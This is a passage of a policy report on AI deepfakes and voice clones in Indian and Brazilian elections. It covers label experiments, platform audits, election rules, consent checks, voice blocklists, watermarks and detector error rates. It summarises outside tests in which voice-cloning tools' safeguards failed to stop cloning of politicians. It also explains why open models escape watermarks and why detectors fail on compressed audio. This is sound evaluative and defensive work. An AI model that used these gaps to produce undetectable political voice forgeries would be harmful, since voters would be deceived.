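Labels have the most experimental evidence. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either without a label or with one of several labels beneath it.

All the labels reduced belief in the post's claim, but the size of the reduction depended on the wording. In the first of two experiments, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, meaning the average person who saw that label believed the claim less than about 56% of people who saw no label. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The largest reduction in the second experiment, 0.34, came from labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading. "AI-generated" on its own, which is closest to what the big platforms use, made almost no difference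 to whether people said they would share the post.

Labelling a text as AI-generated may make readers doubt its accuracy without making it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. On average, support rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who was told that an AI had written the text believed the label, but their support rose almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label (the margin of error was about two points). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that readers in a representative British sample thought a labelled text was less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but their support for the policy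 did not change significantly.

Both experiments used text about policies on which few people have strong views. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers had no particular reason to discount it. But the force of a forged confession depends entirely on the politician having said it, so viewers ought to ignore it once they know it is fake.

Many people are still influenced by a deepfake video after being warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, a fictional local official, secretly filmed, seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Some participants saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor reading the same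 script. Before watching, some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
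| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The warning reduced the deepfake's influence substantially, but about half of the participants who got it still relied on the video. By comparison, only about 10% thought the official was guilty after watching a version in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating words. In each experiment, 45% to 54% of the participants who agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

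Each group had between 34 and 60 people, so any single percentage could be off by 10 to 17 points, but the pattern held in all three experiments. A more serious problem is that the whole story was invented. Participants had no other evidence about the official and may have treated the fake as a clue to what had happened in the story. Voters usually know something about a real politician, which could make it easier to discard a fake. But Pelosi and Buma are real politicians, and the fact-check of their deepfakes did not repair their reputations either.

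Giving viewers other reasons for doubt does not seem to make deepfake warnings more effective. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, people watched a fake witness accuse someone of a crime, and a warning worked no better when the researchers also undermined the witness's credibility.

### Effects on content without a label

Labelling some items also changes how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States to judge 24 posts each. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included some posts with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones. Some groups saw labels on the AI images.

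The label helped slightly with false claims that came with AI images, the posts that worry regulators most. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

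This matters a great deal in India, where cheapfakes outnumbered deepfakes in 2024. Cheapfakes such as old footage with a new caption, or the edited speech by Amit Shah, would correctly carry no AI label. Labelling every synthetic clip could therefore make cheapfakes more believable.

Warning people without telling them which item is fake is even worse. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants who knew that at least one of the videos was a deepfake picked it out without also choosing a real one only 21.6% of the time. Nearly half chose more than one video. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because their reminder made people trust the official's real confession less but did not help them recognise the fake.

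### How often platforms apply labels

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They searched the platforms for words linked to elections, war and public safety, such as "trump" and "flood", and checked a random 400 of the posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, using a definition in EU law that also covers realistic scenes with no real person in them. The platforms had labelled only 14 of these (33%). With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 20% and nearly 50%. In the wider sample, which included posts about AI itself, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

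They also posted images and videos from ten popular AI tools to see whether social media platforms would label them without being told. Fifteen of the 17 files contained a hidden signal identifying them as AI-made, so this was close to the easiest possible test. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Labelling has nevertheless improved. In an earlier test that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads, although the two tests used different files.

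The audit provides little evidence about cloned voices. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged the visuals and used sound only as supporting evidence, because they could not assess audio consistently across languages. Real footage of a politician with a cloned voice over it could therefore have passed as unaltered. Only YouTube has a specific mark for synthetic audio.

Combining the audit with the label experiments gives a rough estimate of the overall benefit. If an "AI-generated" label lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations and platforms apply it to a third of deepfakes, average belief in deepfakes falls by about 0.05 standard deviations. Any rise in belief in the unlabeled two-thirds would reduce this benefit.

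Fact-checkers' labels were also unreliable during the 2024 Indian campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook, introduced a wider set of labels for manipulated posts that April. The Thomson Reuters Foundation then found fact-checked videos on Facebook with the wrong label or none. One edited video, in which Modi seemed to ask people to vote for a rival party, was marked "Partly False" instead of "Altered". On X, a mislabelled clip of the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, had 43,000 views and no correction attached. X published volunteers' notes on misleading posts only if contributors with different views agreed on them, and in a heated campaign they often did not.

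*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found that only a few platforms do more than automatically add a label when a user breaks the rules on disclosing AI use. It also found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform wrongly labels human-made content as AI. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it adds. Such remedies matter because a wrong warning made some participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's research doubt a genuine recording.

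### Whether a label survives WhatsApp

Most labels are part of the platform's page, not the file, so they disappear when someone downloads a clip and sends it on. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the hidden signals from the files, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file.

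They did not test WhatsApp, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. A clip saved from Instagram and forwarded to a village WhatsApp group will normally arrive without Instagram's label. Even if a hidden signal survived saving and forwarding, the recipient would know about it only if WhatsApp checked for it and displayed the result.

A disclosure inside the clip, such as a caption burnt into the picture or a sentence at the start of a recording, stays with the clip when it is forwarded, but it is easy to crop or cut. In the audit, 31 of the 141 posts with computer-generated content had a visible mark of this kind, but in 14 of them the mark was only a small Google Gemini logo in the corner. The DMK's videos of Karunanidhi carried an AI label in 2024, but a party that wants credit for using AI has little reason to hide it.

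### India's removal and labelling rules

On 6 May 2024, after two of the seven phases of voting and about a week after the Shah video spread, the Election Commission of India issued an advisory on deepfakes to political parties. It told them to remove any deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them, to warn those responsible within the party, and to report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms.

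A message can spread widely on WhatsApp in the three hours that the advisory gives parties to act. In the Indian simulation, a viral message reached 60% of users in public groups in 200 minutes, only 20 minutes more than the deadline. The three hours start when the party learns of the clip, not when someone first posts it. The advisory also bound only parties, and the page that promoted fake exit polls in West Delhi, for example, did not present itself as a party account.

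In January 2025, the Commission asked parties to label synthetic images, video and audio with words such as "AI-Generated". In October 2025, before the Bihar election, it required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area of a picture or video, or the first 10% of a sound recording, which is three seconds of a 30-second campaign message. It also told parties to name whoever had made the content, keep records and continue to remove misleading clips within three hours.

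Courts can also order removals, but more slowly. On 10 September 2025 the Bihar branch of Congress posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream. On 17 September the Patna High Court ordered the party to take it down, but by then television news had discussed it at length.

Amendments to India's information technology rules took effect on 20 February 2026, about two months before Tamil Nadu voted. Services that generate synthetic media must label it prominently, with a spoken disclosure at the start for audio, and embed an identifier where technically possible. The largest social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use software to check the answer. All platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36. An earlier draft included the 10% label, but the government dropped it after industry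 objected.

These duties fit public posts better than private messages. WhatsApp would have to listen to a voice note to check whether the user had described it honestly. The rules could still reduce what gets into WhatsApp, since people often copy clips from public platforms. But a forger who runs an open model on his own computer can send the result straight to a group.

### Brazil's ban

Brazil went further in February 2024, when its Superior Electoral Court banned synthetic audio and video that create or alter a person's voice or image to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person has consented or is dead. Under such a rule, the DMK could not have used a clone of Karunanidhi's voice, and Kejriwal's party could not have used a clone of his voice to read out his message from custody. Other uses of AI in campaigns must be labelled, and a candidate who breaks the ban can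 lose their registration or seat.

For the 2026 election, the court also banned publishing new AI-altered content that shows a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban targets the situation Slovakia faced in 2023, when a fake recording appeared too late for an effective reply.

The ban did not end the practice. Flávio Bolsonaro's party played its AI avatar of his father before the official campaign began, and Lupa later counted well over a thousand AI-made items. The count can't show whether the ban worked, because nobody knows how many items there would have been without it.

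### Compliance and effect

Nobody appears to have estimated how any of these rules changed what Indians or Brazilians saw, believed or voted for. An authority can track how many removals it ordered and how quickly they happened, but those figures measure only compliance. A party can comply by removing a clip within three hours, but the rule achieves very little if supporters have already copied the clip to thousands of groups.

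The rules are also hard to evaluate because each took effect nationwide on a single date. Researchers therefore can't compare voters under a rule with voters not under it, and the tools and campaigns were changing at the same time. A partial check is possible in Assam, where the DAHRD foundation collected AI-generated posts from November 2025 to early April 2026. Comparing posts from before and after 20 February, when the new rules began, would show whether a larger share carried a label. A change in the number of posts would be harder to interpret, since parties post more as an election approaches.

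Indian creators told Daepp and colleagues that they feared prosecution. This is the closest thing to evidence that the law deters anyone, but the interviews took place before most of the rules existed.

Platforms could measure the effect of removal on spread with data they already hold. They know how many views a clip was getting each hour before they removed it and how many copies appeared afterwards. Comparing clips they removed quickly with similar clips they removed late would give a first estimate.

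### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the four measures by the strength of the evidence about them, whether or not that evidence is favourable.

| Measure | Best evidence | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Randomised experiments, several with over 1,000 people | Belief and attitudes | Small falls in belief, little change in persuasion, and more trust in unlabelled fakes |
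| Tiplines and fact-checks | Trials of fact-checks, and one matching study of a tipline | Belief for fact-checks, discovery for the tipline | Fact-checks help people who get them, but most group members don't |
| Forwarding limits | WhatsApp's own figures and a simulation | Spread | Slower spread, by an uncertain amount |
| Removal orders and bans | None beyond compliance | None | Unknown |

The school classes on misinformation in Bihar have stronger evidence than any of these, but they take years to reach an electorate.

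Forwarding limits may work better than labels, even though the evidence for them is weaker. The limits apply to every marked message on WhatsApp, in every language, while only a minority of deepfakes are labelled, even on platforms that display labels. If WhatsApp's 70% figure is even half right, the limits have probably reduced people's exposure to false messages more than labels have. The company could measure the effect of its next limit by introducing it first in some randomly chosen districts and publishing the difference in how far messages travelled.

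## Safeguards in voice-cloning tools, watermarks and detectors

Forwarding limits, labels and removal orders take effect after someone has made a clip. Companies that sell voice cloning can act earlier, by refusing to copy a voice or by hiding a signal in the audio so that it can be identified later. Outside testers have counted how often some tools refuse, and researchers have measured how often detection software is wrong. Very little of this testing has involved Indian politicians or Indian languages.

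### Consent checks

The simplest consent check is a box the user ticks to declare that the speaker has agreed. Some tools also require a recording of the speaker reading a set phrase. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the user reads a newly generated script aloud and software compares the live voice with the uploaded sample.

In early 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone one employee's voice from publicly available audio. It used the six tools listed in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and succeeded easily with four. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a declaration, while Descript and Resemble AI required a spoken phrase. ElevenLabs has either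 added its live-reading requirement since then or applies it only to some clones.

Requiring a spoken phrase before cloning a voice gives limited protection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested six popular tools on the voices of eight American, British and EU politicians. Its 240 tests tried to make each politician say five false things, such as admitting to election fraud. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of a set phrase but still produced convincing clips in 99 of 120 tests. These three tools refused none of the requests, and the other 21 clips failed only because they were unconvincing. Speechify and PlayHT, which required no phrase, produced convincing clips in all 80 tests. The group campaigns for binding rules on AI companies, and its own researchers judged which clips were convincing.

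Some services still relied on the user's word in late 2026. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning system that requires a live reading for higher-quality clones but only a declaration for instant ones. Its developers have no policy on public figures beyond requiring consent, and they list both as gaps in their safeguards.

A strict live check would also prevent some authorised clones. Karunanidhi was dead when his party recreated his voice, and Kejriwal could hardly have read out a script for a website while in custody. But the firm that recreated Karunanidhi's voice trained its own speech model, so a website's check would not have affected it.

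### Blocked lists of politicians' voices

A company can also refuse to clone certain people, whoever asks. Its software compares each uploaded sample with a list of blocked voices and rejects any match. ElevenLabs calls its list "No-Go Voices". It keeps the method private, but the software could compare speaker embeddings, which are sets of numbers that summarise voices. The company would then have to choose how similar two embeddings must be to trigger a refusal. A threshold that is too loose would block people who sound like a listed minister, and one that is too strict would miss the minister in a noisy recording.

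In a small test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tool was the only one to block any of the 240 requests counted. It blocked 25 of its 40, or about 10% of the total. Its list of blocked voices stopped every request to imitate Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak or Keir Starmer, with five statements tested for each. The tool blocked none of the 15 requests to imitate Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen or Thierry Breton, and 14 of those produced convincing clips.

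That result fits the way ElevenLabs built the list. The company started with candidates for president or prime minister, beginning with the United States and Britain, and promised to add other languages and elections later. By the American election of November 2024, the list covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). By 2026 the company described the list as covering public officials, candidates and other widely recognised people. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* adds that the company is still evaluating more voices.

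None of this shows whether the list covers a chief minister of Tamil Nadu or a candidate in Bihar. The one test on Indian politicians was much smaller. *AI Voice Clones Used To Spread Disinformation In Madhya Pradesh 2023 Polls* (Rebelo, 2024) describes how BOOM's reporters cloned the voices of Shivraj Singh Chouhan and Kamal Nath, both former chief ministers of Madhya Pradesh, within seconds. The clones told listeners in Hindi to send suspicious messages to BOOM's tipline. BOOM did not name the tool.

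| Outside test | Voices | What the safeguards stopped |
|---|---|---|
| BOOM, January 2024 | Two Indian politicians, in Hindi | 0 of 2 clones |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, May 2024 | Eight American, British and EU politicians | 25 of 240 clips |
| Consumer Reports, March 2025 | One American employee | Easy cloning at 2 of 6 companies |

The percentages cannot be compared because the testers counted different things. The 240 clips came from only 48 pairings of a tool with a voice, and ElevenLabs blocked five of those pairings. Consumer Reports did not use a politician's voice, so its test could not have triggered a safeguard based on a list of public figures. This explains how ElevenLabs could do best in one test and fail the other.

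Even an accurate list of voices may not control how campaigns use a tool. In late 2024 ElevenLabs prohibited the use of its software for political campaigning, including asking for votes, and for imitating candidates and elected officials. Yet in 2025 campaign suppliers in Bihar told reporters that they generated their speech with ElevenLabs. Unless the company had relaxed its rules by then, these paying customers were openly breaking them.

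### Accounts banned after reports from India

When a tool fails to refuse a harmful request, the company can close the account of whoever made the clip, as ElevenLabs did after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. Raina wrote in *Year of elections* that referrals from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in India, which she heads, led ElevenLabs to ban "a series of users" who had generated voices to spread misinformation. She does not say how many referrals or bans there were, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a referral led to a ban.

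A ban also comes too late to stop the clip that prompted it, and how well it prevents further clips depends on how easily the user can open a new account. In the Consumer Reports test, four of the six companies required only a name or email address to sign up. ElevenLabs asks for payment details, which makes it harder for a banned user to return and gives investigators something to trace.

Tools for tracing cloned audio can also fail. Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a free classifier that estimates whether a recording came from its own software. According to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), the classifier gave a likelihood of only 2% for the fake Biden call, although outside analysts traced the audio to the company's software. This may be because phone lines remove much of the detail in a voice.

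### How a watermark works

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated media that software can later detect. An audio watermark is part of the sound wave, unlike metadata, which is a note attached to the file and often disappears when someone uploads or converts the file.

In a simple watermark, the company keeps a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each measurement of the sound wave. A recording might have 16,000 measurements a second. The software adds the pattern to the speech very quietly, at a strength *a*. To find the mark, a detector multiplies each measurement by the matching number in the pattern and averages the results. The positive and negative products nearly cancel in unmarked speech, so the average is close to zero. Marking the speech adds *a* to every product, because each number in the pattern multiplied by itself is +1, so the average is then close to *a*.

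Longer recordings are easier to check because the cancelling improves with length. If *s* is the typical size of the speech signal, the average of *n* products usually differs from zero by about *s* ÷ √*n*. Suppose *a* is 1% of *s*. Over one second, the average differs from zero by about 0.8% of *s*, so the mark barely stands out. Over a 30-second campaign call, the difference falls to about 0.14% of *s*, roughly a seventh of the mark's size.

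Messaging apps compress audio by discarding detail that listeners would not miss, which can weaken an inaudible watermark. If compression halved the watermark's strength in this example, the watermark would be about three and a half times the typical error over 30 seconds and undetectable in a one-second clip.

In 2026 the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to its audio. Fletcher, writing for the company in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says each file gets its own inaudible pattern, which survives trimming, compression and changes of speed. Fletcher also reports a high detection rate and few false alarms but gives no figures for either, before or after compression. In an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Google's hidden signals survived being posted on the platforms, but the audit used images and videos, not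 voice notes.

Tools that read watermarks could help detect fakes that lay a synthetic voice over genuine footage. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* notes that Google's tool can report a watermark in a specific ten-second stretch of a video's sound and none in the pictures. But according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, users check a clip by uploading it to Google's Gemini chatbot, so a villager who hears a voice note would first have to suspect it was fake.

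A watermark also shows which software made a clip, but not whether the clip was meant to deceive. An authorised dub of a Modi speech would carry the same mark as a forged confession if both came from the same company. ElevenLabs began rolling out its watermark two years after the 2024 Indian election, starting with free users, so it could not have helped voters then.

### Why open models escape watermarks

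A company can mark everything its service produces because the audio is generated on its own computers. The developer of an open model cannot ensure that the output carries a mark, because anyone can run the software on their own computer and control every step. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) note in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that people often run open voice software locally and that recent open models match the best quality available. IndicF5, the free system for 11 Indian languages, is an open model. Some commercial developers, including the makers of Alania-2, do not mark their audio either.

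A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a recording is real. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a leaked recording is synthetic. If 30% of clones come from companies that mark their audio, and the detector finds 90% of the marks, it catches 27% of all clones. Finding no mark then lowers her estimate only to 7.5%, by the formula used earlier for the liar's dividend.

### How detectors are trained and scored

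Detectors that do not need a watermark look for traces that speech software leaves by accident. Researchers train them on many recordings labelled real or synthetic. The detector scores each new recording, and its operator chooses the score above which it flags a recording as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings.

Researchers often summarise the trade-off between missing fakes and wrongly flagging real recordings with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an equal error rate of 5%, a detector misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings. Random guessing gives 50%.

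A detector can achieve a low error rate on a standard test by using the wrong clues. Earlier work cited in *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors often rely on silences or traces of the file format, which separate real from fake recordings in one collection but may be absent from the next.

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose fact-checkers scan 10,000 recordings and 1% are synthetic, roughly the share of AI-made images in the Uttar Pradesh groups. A detector with a 5% error rate catches 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 real recordings, so 84% of its alarms are false.

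| Share synthetic | Error rate | Fakes caught | Real recordings flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | 34% | 66 | 3,366 | 98% |
| 30% | 5% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |

When a detector's error rate equals the share of fakes, half of its alarms are false. If 1% of recordings are fake, the detector must therefore be wrong less than 1% of the time for most of its alarms to be correct. The last row could describe a tipline, where people send only what they already doubt. The same software is far more useful there than in a scan of everybody's messages.

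Published accuracy can hide this problem because researchers include many fakes in their test collections. Sharma and colleagues cite one set of recordings of celebrities and politicians in which 17.2 of 37.9 hours were deepfakes. Its makers built it to test detectors, so it doesn't show how often voters hear a fake.

Requiring several tools to agree, as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit did, should help. If three tools each had a 5% error rate and made their mistakes independently, all three would flag only about one of the 9,900 real recordings but about 86 of the 100 fakes. But tools trained on similar recordings tend to make the same mistakes.

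### Brazilian parliamentary speeches

Gris and colleagues tested three detectors on speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. They took 2,000 recordings, 50 from each of 40 speakers, and generated 36,000 fully or partly synthetic ones.

| Detector | Equal error rate, standard test | Equal error rate, Brazilian speeches | Real speeches flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 50% | 90% | 91% |
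| AASIST-L | 1.0% | 54% | 95% | 95% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.1% | 34% | 42% | 75% |

The last two columns use each detector's normal threshold. The two AASIST versions labelled nearly everything fake, so they would have given the same wrong answer for most of the real speeches. Their accuracy was still 86% and 91% because about 95% of the collection was synthetic, and labelling everything fake would have scored about 95%.

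DF-Arena-1B, which its developers trained on recordings in many languages, did best, but its detection rate depended on the cloning software. It caught every clip from XTTS-v2, which was public before India's 2024 election, but only 61% of those from VoxCPM2 and 48% from Qwen3-TTS, both described in 2026 papers. When only a few words in a genuine recording were synthetic, chosen to change the meaning, it caught 9.5% of the clips, and 16% when the researchers had it examine the whole recording instead of the first four seconds. The edited Amit Shah speech, which contained no synthetic sound, would be even harder to detect.

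Accent seems to have had little effect on detection. Gris and colleagues compared speakers from Brazil's five regions, a rough stand-in for accent, and found that the detector DF-Arena-1B's equal error rate differed by 2.3 percentage points between the best and worst regions. The gap between men and women was 2.9 points. The study had only about eight speakers per region, so it could have missed some differences, and a detector that performs badly everywhere can have similar error rates in every region. The researchers also cite an audit of six other detectors that found accent bias in most of them.

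Compression had much larger effects. DF-Arena-1B wrongly flagged 18.7% of real recordings converted to MP3 and 94.8% of those converted to OGG. The MP3 figure is lower than the 42% for the original speeches, so compression does not always raise false alarms, although the compressed set also included recordings that the researchers had cleaned with audio software. WhatsApp stores voice notes as OGG files, which can hold more than one kind of compression, so the 94.8% may not carry over exactly. But a detector with a similar error rate on WhatsApp would flag almost every genuine voice note as fake, and a politician caught on a real recording could cite the result in his defence.

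### Detection in Indian languages

India's main languages differ from each other far more than Brazil's regional accents do. Gris and colleagues cite research in which detection rates varied between languages even when the same kind of speech model had made the clips. They also cite work in which detectors trained on English had equal error rates of 31% to 63% on Portuguese audiobooks. An error rate measured in English is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in Tamil or Marathi.

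The published evidence for Hindi comes largely from individual cases. Before the 2023 state election in Madhya Pradesh, party workers and supporters shared three videos in which Chouhan seemed to doubt his party's chances and one in which Nath seemed to promise to cancel a popular welfare scheme. Siwei Lyu, a detection researcher at the University at Buffalo, tested all four for BOOM with two detection programs, and both programs flagged every video. The company Loccus.ai reached the same conclusion. But BOOM suspected these clips before the tests and did not report a comparison with genuine speeches, so the result does not show how often the programs wrongly flag real recordings.

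Lyu's analysis also found statistical similarities between the clips and audio from ElevenLabs. A fact-checker could pass this lead to the company, though similarity alone does not prove which tool produced the clips.

In a statement reproduced in a Delhi High Court order (2024), India's IT ministry said it had been funding a project on detecting fake speech since December 2021. The project was due to end in December 2024, six months after the general election votes were counted.

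A useful test would run the detectors on genuine and cloned speeches in each major language after sending them through WhatsApp. Phone calls would need a similar test.

### From fewer clones to fewer deceived voters

Among safeguards on generation, blocklists have the clearest measured effect, since one stopped every attempt to clone five politicians. Requiring a spoken phrase made cloning harder but did not reliably prevent it. Neither result shows that fewer forgeries reached voters. The other five companies in the same test blocked none of the 200 clips, so a refusal by one tool reduces fakes only if the forger gives up instead of switching tools. ElevenLabs could provide better evidence by publishing how many attempts its list blocks in each country. Fact-checkers could then see whether clips traced to its software became rarer after it added a state's politicians.

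Detectors affect voters only if somebody acts on the result, such as by attaching a warning. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery videos, a specific warning cut reliance on the fake from about 87% to 47%, and on the real recording from about 90% to 66%. If a platform attached such a warning to everything DF-Arena-1B flagged, which would be 75% of fakes and 42% of real recordings, average reliance would fall to about 57% for fake confessions and 80% for real ones. These figures are only illustrative because they combine an experiment on video with a test on Brazilian audio. If there were 99 real recordings for every fake, most of the people who changed their minds would be doubting a real one.
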